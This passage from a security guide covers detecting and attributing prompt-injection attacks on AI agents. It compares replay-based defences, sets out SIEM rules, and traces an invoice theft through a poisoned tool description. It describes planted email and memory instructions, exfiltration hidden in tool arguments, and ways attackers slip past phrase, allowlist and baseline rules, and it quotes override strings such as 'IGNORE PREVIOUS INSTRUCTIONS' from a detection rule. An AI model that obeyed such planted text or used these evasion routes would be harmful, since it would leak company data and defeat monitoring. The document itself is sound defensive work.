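AgentSentry's main test uses the influence formula, but cleans the content instead of removing it. AgentSentry intervenes if both the proposed action and the action named in step 2 disappear after the cleaning. It also looks for a shift across three successive tool results, and for an action that it recently traced to planted text. After an intervention, the agent continues from the cleaned content.

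The published tests used one replay per condition, so each score was either 0 or 1. One replay may be enough to stop a call as a precaution, but it is weak evidence for an investigator, who can run twenty.

*AgentSentry* reports tests on AgentDojo with three models that are now old (GPT-4o, GPT-3.5-turbo and Qwen3-Max). None of the 949 attacks on each model succeeded, and the system wrongly intervened in 2 to 5 of 97 ordinary tasks. With Qwen3-Max, an ordinary task took 38 seconds on average, up from 17, and used two and a half times as many tokens. When the planted text had to survive over many steps, 11 of 96 attacks succeeded.

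AttriGuard, the system from He and colleagues, rewrites outside content where AgentSentry deletes parts of it. It turns structured data into plain sentences and commands into reports, so "Send the invoices" might become "The text states that the invoices should be sent." A stricter setting also weakens any reasons the text gives. AttriGuard then shows the model this version, together with the agent's earlier actions exactly as they happened, and asks for the next call. The outcome depends on how that call compares with the original one:

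- If the model no longer uses the same tool, AttriGuard blocks the original call.
- If the tool and its arguments are the same, the call goes ahead.
- If only the arguments differ, a second model judges whether the call still fits the user's request.

The agent continues its real work with the unaltered content because rewriting can damage an account number or a date, and because He and colleagues found that agents completed fewer tasks when they worked only from the rewritten text.

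In their tests on AgentDojo, with 882 attack cases and four models, standard attacks almost never succeeded. The average time per task roughly tripled, from 11 to 32 seconds with Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 14 to 41 with Llama 3.3 70B. The researchers also tested an automated attacker that had full knowledge of the defence and could adjust its text up to 200 times per case. It succeeded in 6.6 percent of 61 cases with Gemini and 9.8 percent with Llama.

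*AgentSentry* reports weaker results for AttriGuard. In its tests, between 1.5 and 7.3 percent of attacks got past AttriGuard on average, and AttriGuard intervened wrongly in 21 to 26 percent of ordinary tasks. The two papers used different models and attacks, and each team found its own system best overall. The AttriGuard paper also left out tasks in which a user leaves a decision to outside content, where a replay is most likely to mislead.

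### Comparison with the user's request

A replay can't show whether anyone wanted the action, so the investigator has to compare the action with what the user asked for. This is hard because people leave out many of the steps their requests require. A user who asks an agent to send a report to an auditor doesn't mention finding or opening the file, though the agent has to do both.

AgentTracer first expands the request into a list of authorised steps. It sorts operations into 11 classes, such as reading, deleting and sending. For each class, a knowledge base lists the normal supporting steps, the allowed targets and the conditions that apply. AgentTracer then checks the operation, target and constraints of every tool call.

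Yao and colleagues give the example of a request to summarise a payroll file if the total exceeds $1 million, and to send only the summary to an outside auditor. Opening the file passes, but deleting it would fail on the operation. Sending the summary to a different address would fail on the target, and sending the whole file to the auditor would fail on a constraint.

In the invoice run, fetching thirty invoices clearly does not match Dana's question. The mismatch is less obvious for the call to the enrichment server, because that tool is meant to check bank details. Comparing only tool names would have missed the theft, because the agent sent the wrong data to the right destination.

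Yao and colleagues tested the full AgentTracer system on 600 successful attacks, which they mixed into five months of ordinary logs with 1,800 requests and 9,000 tool calls. AgentTracer found the exact line where the malicious text entered in 94 percent of cases. It identified 90 percent of the attacker's tool calls, and 94 percent of the calls it attributed to the attack did belong to it. In a separate test on 100 attacks, the share of entry points found fell from 91 to 64 percent when the researchers replaced the detailed list of authorised steps with a direct question to a language model about whether each step departed from the request.

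On 100 runs without attacks, AgentTracer wrongly marked 13 of 369 legitimate steps, or 3.5 percent. Yao and colleagues didn't trace those marks back to a source, so their results don't show how often AgentTracer would attribute a model's mistake to a document that didn't cause it, which is the error an investigator should worry about most. They also don't report absolute running times or token counts, only that analysing the full history without first narrowing it down took 31 percent more time and 51 percent more tokens.

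### Influence without authority

Content often causes an action legitimately. If Dana tells the agent to pay the amount on an invoice, the invoice has to determine the amount. In a replay without the invoice, the agent would hardly ever pay that exact sum, so the influence score would be close to 1 even though nothing was wrong.

An injected action therefore needs two findings. Let A be the set of actions that the user and the operator authorised for this run. Content *x* from an untrusted source injected action *a* when:

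I(x, a) > 0 and a ∉ A

A is much smaller than R(g), the set of everything the agent's account is allowed to do. Stealing the invoices was in R(g) but not in A.

In *Influence Is Not Authority*, Ahad, Hossain and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when a defence measures only influence. They built 24 pairs of cases. In a typical pair, the user asks the agent to send money to Alice. The user gives her account number in one version, while in the other the agent looks up the same number with a banking tool. The user has authorised the same transfer in both versions.

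The researchers scored each action by how much the user's request supported it compared with outside content. To estimate the support from a source, they removed that source and measured how much less likely the action became. A lower score was more suspicious. Moving the number from the request to the tool lowered the score in all 24 pairs with both scoring models, by an average of 1.18 with one and 1.01 with the other.

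They then changed the recipient to Mallory, whom the user had never mentioned. This lowered the score by a further 0.53 and 0.46 on average, but the score changed about twice as much in response to a harmless lookup. A threshold that flagged no authorised actions caught only 12 of 48 unauthorised ones with the first model and 18 of 48 with the second.

AttriGuard had a related problem in the researchers' tests. It blocked 47 percent of authorised calls and 36 percent of unauthorised ones, a difference that could be due to chance. Unauthorised calls were more likely to match the replay exactly, and exact matches went ahead without the second model's review. After some interventions, the version they tested also skipped its check on the next tool calls. In live runs, 18 of 168 sensitive calls went through unchecked, so an investigator can't assume that AttriGuard examined every call it didn't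 block.

These are constructed cases, and in the scoring tests the researchers supplied the unauthorised action, so the percentages don't predict error rates in a company. The result is still strong evidence against treating an influence score as conclusive, because a finance agent that constantly looks things up would produce high scores during its normal work.

Users can delegate part of a decision, and the investigator has to work out which part. AgentTracer sensibly limits each source to what the user delegated to it. If the user says to pay the bill in bill.txt, the file may supply only the payee and the amount. If the user says to configure a system according to a manual, the manual may also supply the steps. But if the manual refers to a spreadsheet, the agent may use the spreadsheet only as data. An instruction hidden in one of its cells has no authority, because the user delegated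 only to the manual.

### A supplier's new bank details

An email that appears to come from Alder Paper says the company has changed banks and asks customers to use a new account. It is polite and doesn't mention AI. Whether the agent's response counts as an injected action depends on what Dana had asked for.

| Dana's request | What the agent does | Did the email influence it? | Did anyone authorise it? |
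|---|---|---|---|
| "Summarise today's supplier mail." | Changes the account in the vendor database | Yes | No |
| "Pay Alder Paper's March invoice." | Pays the new account | Yes | The payment, but probably not the account |
| "Make the changes that suppliers ask for in this folder." | Changes the account in the vendor database | Yes | Dana did, but company policy may forbid it |

In every row, the agent could take the action in 18 of 20 replays with the email and 0 of 20 without it, so an investigator can't use these replays to tell the three cases apart.

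The first is an injected action. It would still be one if Alder Paper really had changed banks, because a request for a summary doesn't authorize a supplier to edit the database.

The payment is the hardest case. Dana chose the payee, but the account number had to come from another source, as in the transfer to Alice. An investigator who compared the payment with her request would see a payment to Alder Paper, as she wanted. The two cases differ in where the account number came from. The finance team expects account numbers to come from the vendor database, but this one came from an outsider's email. An argument-level label would reveal the discrepancy if the company has a rule about where account numbers may come from.

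AgentSentry and AttriGuard could both miss this payment, because they remove instructions and keep facts. The cleaned content may still contain the new account number, and the model may still use it. *AgentSentry* tested attacks adapted to its own defence, and 2 of the 19 working attacks got through. Both supplied a false recipient as an ordinary-looking fact. An investigator can get a clearer answer by changing the account number in the email and replaying the run. If the payment goes to the changed number, the email supplied the account number.

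In the last case, Dana handed the decision to her suppliers. AttriGuard (He et al.) excludes this kind of delegation from its scope, because an attacker who can edit a to-do list doesn't need an injection when the user has told the agent to complete the list. *When Tool Outputs Become Commands* excludes it too. However, if company policy requires a phone call before anyone changes a supplier's bank details, Dana couldn't waive that with a broad instruction to the agent, and the operator never authorised the change.

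Analyzing the run can't show who really wrote the email or whether Alder Paper has a new bank. To check, someone has to call the supplier on a number the company already had.

### Paraphrased instructions and old memories

Models rarely copy text word for word. An agent might read an email that demands copies of all unpaid invoices and write in its working notes, "Fraud check requires unpaid invoices." A search for the email's text or hash won't find that note. Changes in wording can also cause errors in graphs. Yao and colleagues found that AgentTracer could attach a decision to the wrong object when the agent used different names for the same thing. Labels are more reliable under paraphrasing if the harness labels each note according to everything the model had read when it wrote the note. A harness that only looks for matching strings will lose the label the first time the model paraphrases.

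A paraphrase can also make a replay lead to the wrong conclusion. If the investigator deletes the email but leaves the note, the model may still fetch the invoices in 18 of 20 replays, and the email will appear not to have caused the fetch. AttriGuard seems vulnerable to this error because it keeps the agent's earlier actions unchanged, and those can include reasoning that repeats the instruction. AgentSentry depends on finding the suspect passage in the original content. In a trial on OpenClaw, a platform for agents that run on a user's own machine, AgentSentry raised no alarm in 7 of 120 attacks, and in 4 of those it found no passage it could match to the source.

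An investigator can address this by restarting the run from just before the agent read the email, removing the email, and letting the model regenerate everything that follows. This takes longer, and the new runs will differ from the original for reasons unrelated to the email. He and colleagues kept the earlier actions fixed to avoid that problem. An investigator who restarts from an earlier point needs many replays and should count how many include the action at any point.

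When an instruction reaches the agent through memory, as one from a web page did in CoSnitch, the investigator has to show both that the page caused the memory entry and that the entry caused the action. If Copilot saved the instruction on Monday and acted on it on Thursday, replaying Thursday's run without the entry could show that the entry caused the action, but not where the entry came from. To show that, the investigator has to find the run that created the entry and replay it without the web page. The investigator also has to check whether the user authorized what Copilot did in each run, since on Monday the user had asked for a summary and not for anything to be saved.

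Yao and colleagues suggest extending AgentTracer by joining the graphs of the two runs at the stored entry. In an exploratory test on 45 attacks that crossed sessions, AgentTracer found the entry point in more than 85 percent, but they consider the sample too small for a general conclusion. SARA clears its records when a task ends, so a label it made on Monday is gone by Thursday unless the memory store itself keeps it. If the records of Monday's run no longer exist, the investigator may be able to prove that the entry caused the action but not identify the page behind it.

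Memory also makes it harder to tell whether anyone authorised an action. Dana may have told the agent weeks ago to send a copy of every unpaid invoice to the company's auditors, and the agent may have saved that as a standing instruction, which her request on Thursday wouldn't mention. Before calling the action unauthorised, the investigator has to check what she and the operator asked for in earlier runs too.

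## Which detection rules flag injected actions?

Detection rules pick out the few tool calls worth investigating, since replaying every call a company's agents make twenty times is impractical. The rules run on every record, so their conditions have to be simple enough for a SIEM to test quickly, such as whether a tool's description has changed or whether the agent read an outsider's email earlier in the same trace.

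### Text patterns and classifier verdicts

The simplest rules search what an agent reads for phrases that attackers use. Splunk's *MCP Prompt Injection*, a published rule for the Splunk SIEM, searches logged MCP messages for seven fixed strings. They include "New directive", "ignore all security", "SYSTEM PROMPT OVERRIDE" and the best-known one, "IGNORE PREVIOUS INSTRUCTIONS". The rule has three steps:

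1. It keeps messages marked as inbound that contain at least one of the strings.
2. It groups them by host and log source, and collects the file paths, database queries and suspicious text they contain.
3. It raises an alert for each group, with a risk score of 50.

The rule is off by default. Once a team turns it on, it runs every hour on records 10 to 70 minutes old, so the alert comes at least 10 minutes after the message and sometimes more than an hour after.

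The messages come from a Splunk add-on. According to Soto's *When AI Tools Turn Against You*, the add-on uses wrapper scripts to capture what an MCP server sends and receives. A team should check which direction its log counts as inbound, because a rule that checks the agent's requests but not the tools' results will miss most planted text.

A phrase search catches attackers who copy a well-known payload. It misses EchoLeak's email and the invoice agent's altered tool description, which both read like ordinary business text. It also fires on harmless text, and Splunk lists security tests, training material about prompt injection, and users who quote an attack they have seen. Soto concedes that a malicious instruction can be identical to a harmless one. For example, a stranger trying to steal invoices could email the same request a finance director would normally make, "Send me the unpaid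 invoices."

A classifier can recognise wording that no one has listed. It scores each text, and the rule fires when the score is above a threshold the team chooses. PromptMon, an open-source library that engineer Anshumaan Mishra released in May 2026, works this way. According to Republic World's *Logging the AI*, it can score prompts with a separate model and send them to Splunk along with the agent's tool calls.

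Microsoft 365 Copilot already runs a classifier and puts the verdict in the `XPIADetected` field of its audit record. KQL Search's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*, a query from a site where analysts share searches for Microsoft's security products, raises an alert when that field is true. A shortened version looks like this:

```
CopilotActivity
| where TimeGenerated > ago(1h)
| where RecordType == "CopilotInteraction"
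| mv-expand item = LLMEventData.AccessedResources
| where tobool(item.XPIADetected) == true
| summarize Hits = count(), Sites = make_set(tostring(item.SiteUrl))
    by AgentName, ActorName
```

`mv-expand` gives each item that Copilot read its own row. The query keeps the flagged rows from the past hour and groups them by agent and user. The full version also collects conversation IDs and network addresses, and it raises a high-severity alert. It keeps each item's web address but not its ID, which a team should add because an investigator may need it to find one email in a large mailbox. To run the query in Microsoft Sentinel, a company first has to import Copilot's audit log. *The Microsoft Copilot Data Connector for Microsoft Sentinel* (Lowe, 2026) announced a connector for this in public preview.

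A true value usually means the attack failed. Microsoft says Copilot ignores planted instructions once it has detected them, so most successful attacks will have a false value. The alert is still useful because the attacker may try again with different wording, and other agents may read the same file.

Microsoft Defender has built-in alerts for these detections, but only when they involve a risky user, network address or session. That suits direct injection, but the victim of an indirect injection may have an account with no signs of risk, so a rule that alerts on the flag alone covers more cases. Microsoft's announcement mentions only SharePoint files as a source of indirect injection, so a team should test whether a planted email also sets the flag.

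Another shared query, KQL Search's *HUNT 26 M365 Copilot XPIA Jailbreak Detections 30d*, calculates a risk score for each user from thirty days of signals. An indirect injection adds three points and a direct injection adds one. Ranking users this way can mislead, because the person at the top may simply be an accountant who gets a lot of mail from suppliers. The query also searches audit records for phrases such as "pretend you are", which will rarely match because Copilot's audit log doesn't contain the text of prompts.

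### Sequence rules

A sequence rule flags any run in which an agent reads untrusted content and then does something sensitive without a person's approval, regardless of how the content is worded. This is the closest a simple rule can get to the definition of an injected action. The rule needs a trace ID, trust labels and a record of approvals in the log.

Most published sequence rules join other events. Elastic's *GenAI Process Performing Encoding/Chunking Prior to Network Activity* looks for an AI program that encodes or compresses data and then opens a network connection. That sequence would match an attack like the one in AgentSight's test if the agent had encoded the stolen file first. A rule by David Alonso in KQL Search's *Microsoft 365 Copilot* series looks for a change to Copilot's settings or plug-ins, followed within 24 hours by a detected injection or a data-loss warning. It joins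 the two events if they involve the same agent or user. If an administrator installs a hostile plug-in for the whole company and it misuses another employee's agent, the rule may not connect the installation to the later detection or warning.

Neither rule links an outsider's text to what the agent did next. The following pseudocode does, using the fields from the minimum record:

```
RULE      Sensitive action after untrusted content
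RUNS ON   every tool_call record, here named ACTION
WINDOW    24 hours before ACTION, within the same trace

# Is the action sensitive?
privileged = ACTION.tool is in PRIVILEGED_TOOLS
outbound   = ACTION.destination is outside COMPANY_SYSTEMS
IF neither is true: stop

# Had the agent read untrusted content?
SOURCES = earlier records in the window where
       type = item_read         and trust = outside
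    OR type = tool_call         and result_trust = outside
    OR type = memory_read       and trust = outside
    OR type = tool_description  and hash != approved_hash
IF SOURCES is empty: stop

# Exclusions
IF the agent runs in a test environment: stop
IF a person approved ACTION after seeing its destination
   and all its arguments: stop
IF REVIEWED_CALLS lists this tool and destination with the same
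   argument names, and each value is within its length limit: stop
IF request_covers(ACTION): save as "suppressed" and stop

# Severity
severity = medium
IF privileged, or an earlier call in the trace used a tool
   in CONFIDENTIAL_TOOLS: severity = high
IF any source has a changed hash or a classifier flag:
   severity = critical

ALERT with the user, the request, ACTION and SOURCES
```

`PRIVILEGED_TOOLS` lists the tools that can do damage inside the company, for example by paying a bill, deleting records or changing a supplier's bank details. `CONFIDENTIAL_TOOLS` lists the tools that fetch data the company would not want leaked. Someone has to maintain both lists, and a new tool should count as sensitive until that person has classified it.

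The rule treats an outside supplier's tool description as untrusted only when the text differs from the version the company approved. Every run that can use the tool has the description in its context, so if the rule treated all such descriptions as untrusted, it would fire on every enrichment call.

The window can be long because the trace ID limits the search to one run. A longer window only adds earlier steps of that run, and any of them may still influence the model. The 24-hour limit keeps the search manageable, but it misses an instruction that has been in memory for three weeks, so the rule also checks the trust label on each stored entry that the agent reads.

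The list of reviewed calls needs the most care. If it contained only the names of approved servers, it would suppress the alert for the invoice theft. Each entry should also specify the allowed arguments. For instance, an entry could allow `enrich` to send `enrich.example` a vendor's name of up to 100 characters. The length limit stops an attacker from putting thirty invoices in the name field, but the attacker could still steal a few words at a time.

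Agents that browse the web need a narrower definition of an outbound action. Opening any page sends a request to an outside server, so the rule would fire on the second page of any search. A team could count a page request as outbound only if its URL contains data from earlier in the run or a long encoded string. CoSnitch's request, which carried an encoded email, would still count.

Microsoft (2026) described a harder case in January. A finance agent processes every message that arrives in a company's invoice mailbox, records the payment details and sends the sender a confirmation. An attacker's email contains hidden instructions to search the agent's knowledge base for unrelated sensitive information and send back the results. The sequence rule would fire on every message, because the agent's job is to read mail from strangers and reply. One solution is to give the agent a separate tool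 that sends confirmations from a fixed template, and put only that tool on the reviewed list. An email the agent writes freely would then still raise an alert.

In Microsoft's scenario, Defender stops the attack before the agent searches anything. Copilot Studio sends Defender the planned action, the search terms, the results of earlier steps and the context of the email that started the run. Defender allows or blocks the action. A company can likewise run the sequence rule in its own gateway and hold the call until someone reviews it. A SIEM normally receives the record only after the call has gone through.

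When Defender blocks an action, the SOC receives only an informational alert, which busy analysts may never open. Verboon's *Copilot Defender Threat Protection* includes a query that lists each blocked action and the name of the detection that stopped it. A SOC could run it daily to see which agents attackers are targeting.

### Privilege rules

An agent that handles invoices has no reason to create administrators. A privilege rule takes the directory and cloud logs that the SOC already collects, compares them with the company's list of agent identities, and fires when an agent does any of the following:

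- adds an account, including its own, to a role or group;
- attaches a new set of permissions to an account;
- consents to an application, which gives that software lasting access to data such as mail;
- creates a credential, such as an access key.

New credentials and application consents are especially dangerous because they outlast the run. If a planted instruction makes an agent create an access key and send it to an attacker, the attacker can use it a week later without going through the agent.

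The rule should check both the user and the actor in each record. If the agent works in Dana's browser session, the SOC has to match the change with a tool call in the harness's log. If an agent manages accounts, for example on a help desk, the company can list the groups it may change and require a matching support ticket, but a change to the agent's own rights should always raise an alert.

Agents can also change rights inside a database, and the directory's logs don't record those changes. Soto shows queries, sent to a PostgreSQL database through an MCP server, that are meant to give particular users more privileges. RuleHound's *MCP Postgres Suspicious Query* summarises a Splunk rule for this, which looks for SQL keywords associated with privilege escalation, credential theft and attempts to map the database. The rule is one of five in Splunk's *Suspicious MCP Activities*. Only the phrase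 search in that set is designed to raise alerts directly, while the other four are hunting searches, which analysts use when they are already looking for threats.

Someone may also give an agent new abilities from outside. Elastic's *AWS Bedrock Agent or Action Group Manipulation* rule detects changes to agents on Amazon's Bedrock service and to their action groups, which define what the agents can do. Elastic warns that developers and deployment software routinely make such changes, and advises analysts to look for a matching change request.

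Privilege rules have few innocent triggers when an agent's job is narrow, but they miss attacks like the invoice theft, which changed nobody's permissions.

### Cross-domain rules

In directory domains, the rule for an agent can be stricter than the one for people. A service account may need only three servers, so the SOC can list them and alert when event 4624 shows the account logging on anywhere else, even without an earlier group change.

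The same approach works for cloud accounts and tenants. In AWS, the rule fires when an agent's role calls AssumeRole for an account not on the agent's list. In Microsoft's cloud, it fires when the agent's identity signs in to a resource tenant other than its home tenant, unless the company has approved that tenant. The Microsoft version requires the application sign-in log.

The usual rule for internet domains looks for ones the agent has not contacted before. Elastic's *GenAI Process Connection to Unusual Domain* does this on Macs. It monitors programs such as Claude, Cursor and Ollama, and the tools that start local MCP servers, and raises a medium-severity alert when one of them contacts a new domain. Elastic expects false positives when a supplier changes its servers or a developer tries a new tool.

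To reduce those alerts, the rule ignores a long list of domains, including `*.amazonaws.com`, `*.github.io` and Cloudflare's storage service, where anyone can open an account. An attacker who collects stolen data in rented Amazon storage will therefore not trigger the rule. EchoLeak exploited a similar weakness by routing data through Microsoft Teams.

A new-destination rule works well when the attacker needs an address that the company has never used. In another of Microsoft's scenarios, an employee plants instructions in a shared document. The agent reads a confidential file that the employee can't open, then tries to email the contents to the attacker's domain. If the company logs the recipient's domain for every email its agents send, the rule can catch the attempt.

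When the destination is already approved, a rule has to detect theft from the data being sent. Microsoft recommends data loss prevention for this, which inspects a tool call's arguments for sensitive information and blocks the call if it finds any. A check for bank details or invoice numbers could have stopped the enrichment call even though its destination was on the allowlist.

### Change rules

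A change rule compares part of an agent's setup with an earlier version. The most valuable comparison is between each tool's description and the version the company approved. trackr.live's *Detecting MCP Rug Pulls When an Approved Tool Rewrites Its Own Description*, a practitioner's guide, sets it up like this:

1. A gateway records the list of tools that each server sends.
2. Software puts each tool's fields in a fixed order and computes a hash. Without the fixed order, a server that sends the same fields in a different sequence would seem to have changed them.
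3. The SIEM looks up the approved hash for that server and tool, and raises an alert if the new one differs.

The guide's sample query ignores tools with no approved hash, so an attacker could add a new tool to a trusted server without raising an alert. It also compares only the hash of the tool's description, although the gateway records a hash of the argument schema too. An attacker could therefore hide an instruction in the schema's explanatory text.

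Most changes to tool descriptions are harmless, because developers reword them when they release a new version. trackr.live suggests sending a change to the SOC only if the server's version number has stayed the same, and queuing the rest for reapproval. But the version number is weak evidence, because the server's owner chooses it. The attacker behind postmark-mcp, for example, published the malicious code as a normal new release. The queue is safe only if agents can't use a changed tool until someone has read its new description.

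The gateway also doesn't cover servers that developers run on their own laptops. For these, the SOC can monitor the files that tell an AI tool which servers to load. Elastic's rule *Unusual Process Modifying GenAI Configuration File* flags unfamiliar programs that edit those files. Elastic notes that a prompt injection can also make the AI tool edit them itself. That may be harder to spot, because the tool can legitimately change its own settings.

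Rules can also flag changes in a tool call's arguments. In *MCP security risks*, a guide to writing rules for Datadog's SIEM, Mooney recommends watching for a trusted tool that suddenly makes calls with new parameters or to new addresses. The SIEM keeps the argument names it has seen for each tool over a set period, such as the past 30 days, and alerts when a new one appears. An attacker can avoid the alert by putting the data in an argument the tool already uses.

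Memory needs its own rule. It should fire when all of the following hold:

- the agent saves a memory entry after reading untrusted content in the same run;
- the entry tells the agent what to do in future, with words such as "always" or "whenever the user asks";
- the user's request did not ask the agent to remember anything.

This rule would catch the CoSnitch attack, where the user wanted only a summary of a web page. It would miss a planted fact, such as a false account number for Alder Paper, because the entry contains no instruction. A cautious company could drop the second condition for agents that make payments.

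### Deviation from the agent's baseline

A baseline rule learns what an agent normally does and fires when it does something very different. It usually measures the distance in standard deviations:

z = (x − μ) / σ

Here *x* is today's value, μ is the average and σ is the standard deviation, which measures how much the value normally varies. Suppose the invoice agent fetches two invoices per run on average, with a standard deviation of 1.5. A run that fetches thirty has a *z* of about 19, which would exceed almost any threshold.

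For a rule that flags outliers, the choice of what to measure matters more than the formula. RuleHound's *AWS Bedrock Claude Unusually Large Prompts* describes a Splunk rule that measures prompt length and fires at 15 standard deviations above the average. If prompts average 2,000 tokens with a standard deviation of 500, the threshold is 9,500 tokens. A planted instruction of fifty words would barely change the length, so the rule would catch only an attack that added a lot of text.

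Mooney counts the calls to each tool and checks whether an argument's value fits its usual pattern. If a tool for searching support tickets normally receives queries such as `state:open`, a query containing a command to download a script will stand out. She suggests combining the two checks, since a burst of calls followed by strange arguments is better evidence than either alone.

Another of her rules flags a rise in failed calls, which can happen when a hidden prompt makes an agent repeatedly try to open something it isn't allowed to. Her example counts the web error codes 401 and 500. A team should also count 403, the usual code when a server recognises the caller but refuses permission.

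Rules can also raise the priority of existing security alerts, though this doesn't detect anything new. A rule from Elastic (2026) marks any alert its endpoint software raises about a program as critical if that program, or the one that launched it, is an AI tool such as Cursor or Claude. By Elastic's description, the rule checks only one generation back, so if an agent starts a shell, which starts a script, which downloads malware, the rule may not link the malware to the agent.

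Baselines also work badly for new agents, which have no history, and for general assistants, whose users ask for something different every day. Baselines suit agents that do one repetitive job. Even then, the first employee who asks for every unpaid invoice at the end of the quarter will trigger a false alert, and an attacker can avoid triggering one by stealing two invoices at a time.

### The invoice run

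The table applies these rules to the eight records of the invoice agent's run, assuming that the company keeps the whole minimum record and that the agent normally sends only a vendor's name to the enrichment server.

| Rule | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Splunk's phrase search | No alert | The planted text contains none of the phrases |
| `XPIADetected` query | Probably no alert | The flag applies to files and other items Copilot read, not to tool descriptions |
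| Sequence | Critical alert at record 6, 14:05:13 | Changed description, then confidential data sent outside |
| Privilege | No alert | Nobody's rights changed |
| New destination | No alert | The enrichment server was on the allowlist |
| Changed description | Alert at record 2, 14:05:02 | The two hashes differ |
| New argument | Alert at record 6, 14:05:13 | The agent had never sent `context` before |
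| Memory write | No alert | The agent saved nothing |
| Baseline | Alert at record 5, 14:05:08 | Thirty invoices in place of the usual two |

The sequence rule gives the most useful alert because it shows the stolen data, its destination and the altered description together. But the call in record 6 is itself the theft, so the analyst learns of it too late to stop it unless a gateway holds the call while the rule runs.

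The changed description is visible 11 seconds before the data leaves. No analyst can react in that time, so the harness has to disable the tool automatically when the hashes differ. The company can gain time by having the gateway fetch the tool list every hour, even when nobody is using the agent. If the developer pushed the update on Monday night and Dana asked her question on Tuesday afternoon, the company would have had most of a day to read the new text. A hostile server could defeat the hourly checks by sending them the clean description and sending the altered one to real runs, so the comparison at the start of each run is still necessary.

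With only Copilot's audit record, the SOC would be left with the baseline rule, and that only if the record lists the invoices separately.

### A statement for the auditor

The sequence rule will also match plenty of honest work. Suppose Dana asks the same agent to forward a supplier's statement:

```
1  09:12:04 trace=5c19 type=request user=dana agent=agent-invoice-03
   text="Email Alder Paper's March statement to kim@auditor.example."

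2  09:12:07 trace=5c19 type=item_read source=alder-paper.example
   name="March statement" trust=outside hash=e702

3  09:12:11 trace=5c19 type=tool_call tool=send_email
   args={"to":"kim@auditor.example","attachment":"e702",
         "body":"Please find the statement attached."}
   user=dana actor=agent-invoice-03 approval=not_required
   destination=auditor.example
```

The agent read a document from outside the company, then sent data to another outside company, and nobody approved the email. Without the request check, the rule would raise an alert. The check, `request_covers`, asks whether Dana's own words account for the action:

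```
request_covers(ACTION) is true when
    the request asks for this kind of operation
    AND the request names the recipient, or the recipient came from
        a trusted record that the request refers to
    AND the request covers everything that ACTION sends
```

Dana asked for an email, typed Kim's address herself and named the statement. The attachment has the same hash, e702, as the document in record 2. All three conditions hold, so the rule saves the match as "suppressed" and raises no alert. The saved match would help an investigator if Kim's mailbox later turned out to belong to an attacker.

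Now suppose the statement contains a hidden line telling the agent to attach all unpaid invoices as well. The operation and recipient still match the request, but the attachments don't, so the alert fires. The alert has high severity because the agent had to call `list_invoices` first. If the hidden line added a second recipient instead, the check would fail on the address.

People are rarely as precise as Dana is here. She might instead write "send it to our auditor" and leave the agent to find the address. If the agent looks Kim up in the company's directory, the address comes from a trusted record and the check should pass. If the agent takes an address from the statement, the check should fail, even if it is labeled as the auditor's.

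A program can compare addresses and hashes, but working out that "our auditor" means Kim requires a language model. That model should see Dana's request and the structured parts of the call, but not the supplier's statement, because the statement's hidden text could lead the model to conclude that Dana wanted the invoices sent. The email's body is also a problem because the agent may have copied the attacker's words into it. One workaround is to replace the body with its length and a list of the items the agent read before writing it. The rule can then treat a short body as harmless if the agent had read nothing confidential.

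Some runs, like those of the agent that handles the invoice mailbox, have no user request, so the check has to use the operator's instructions. These should be specific, because an instruction like "Help with finance" would cover almost anything the attacker wanted.

### Labels from MITRE ATLAS and OWASP

MITRE ATLAS is a catalogue of attacks on AI systems, similar to ATT&CK. MITRE worked with the security company Zenity to add techniques for agents. One of them, *Exfiltration via AI Agent Tool Invocation*, describes an attacker who hides data in a tool's input as part of a seemingly legitimate action, which is what happened to the invoices. *AI Agent Tool Poisoning* covers changes to a tool's description and parameters, and presents them mainly as a way to keep influence over an agent.

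OWASP, a non-profit that publishes widely used lists of software weaknesses, has a separate top ten for agents. Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario (2025) introduced it in *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* with real examples, including EchoLeak for the first entry, Agent Goal Hijack.

| Rule | MITRE ATLAS | OWASP agentic list |
|---|---|---|
| Text patterns and classifiers | AML.T0051, LLM Prompt Injection | ASI01, Agent Goal Hijack |
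| Untrusted read, then sensitive action | AML.T0051; AML.T0086, Exfiltration via AI Agent Tool Invocation | ASI01; ASI02, Tool Misuse |
| Change of rights | ATT&CK's Account Manipulation fits better | ASI03, Identity and Privilege Abuse |
| New directory domain, cloud account or tenant | ATT&CK's Lateral Movement tactic fits better | ASI03 |
| New internet destination | AML.T0086 | ASI02 |
| Changed tool description | AML.T0110, AI Agent Tool Poisoning | ASI04, Agentic Supply Chain Vulnerabilities |
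| Instruction saved to memory | AML.T0080, AI Agent Context Poisoning | ASI06, Memory and Context Poisoning |
| Deviation from baseline | Depends on the event | Depends on the event |

One attack can have several labels. Microsoft puts the invoice case under ASI02 for the misused tool and ASI04 for the compromised supplier. It would also fit ASI01, because the altered description gave the agent a new goal.

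A SOC that imports rules should check their labels before using them to measure its coverage. Verboon's query labels AML.T0054 as "Tool Manipulation", but ATLAS uses that ID for jailbreaks, so a team that counted the query toward its coverage of tool attacks would be counting the wrong technique.

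## How accurate are these detections, and how many false alarms do they raise?

A detection rule can catch nearly every injected action and still be of little use, because analysts also have to check every ordinary action that it flags by mistake. Its accuracy comes down to these rates:

- The true-positive rate (TPR), also called recall, is the share of injected actions that the rule flags.
- The false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of legitimate actions that it flags.
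- Precision is the share of its alerts that are true detections.

A team can measure the TPR on attacks alone and the FPR on ordinary work alone. Precision also depends on how common attacks are.

### The base-rate problem

Suppose a company's agents make 100,000 tool calls a day, of which 5 are injected. A rule with a TPR of 90 percent and an FPR of 1 percent catches 4.5 of the injected calls on an average day. It also flags 1 percent of the other 99,995, which makes about 1,000 false alarms. Its precision is:

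4.5 / (4.5 + 999.95) ≈ 0.45%

Analysts would have to open more than 200 alerts to find one real attack. At ten minutes each, reviewing a day's alerts would take 167 hours, enough to fill eight-hour shifts for 21 people.

If the false positive rate is 0.01 percent, the same rule raises about 10 false alarms a day and its precision increases to about 31 percent. One analyst could check a day's alerts in two and a half hours.

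In general, if π is the share of calls that are injected:

precision = π·TPR / (π·TPR + (1 − π)·FPR)

When attacks are this rare, precision depends far more on the FPR than on the TPR. Catching all 5 injected calls would raise the first rule's precision only from 0.45 to 0.50 percent. For half of its alerts to be true, the rule could raise only one false alarm per 22,000 legitimate calls.

The figure of 5 in 100,000 is an assumption, and precision is sensitive to it. The better version of the rule would have a precision of 82 percent with 50 injected calls a day, but 4 percent with one every two days.

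Some detectors give one verdict per run. If runs average 20 tool calls, the company has 5,000 runs a day. If the 5 injected calls fall in different runs, one run in 1,000 contains an attack.

### Classifiers on tool outputs

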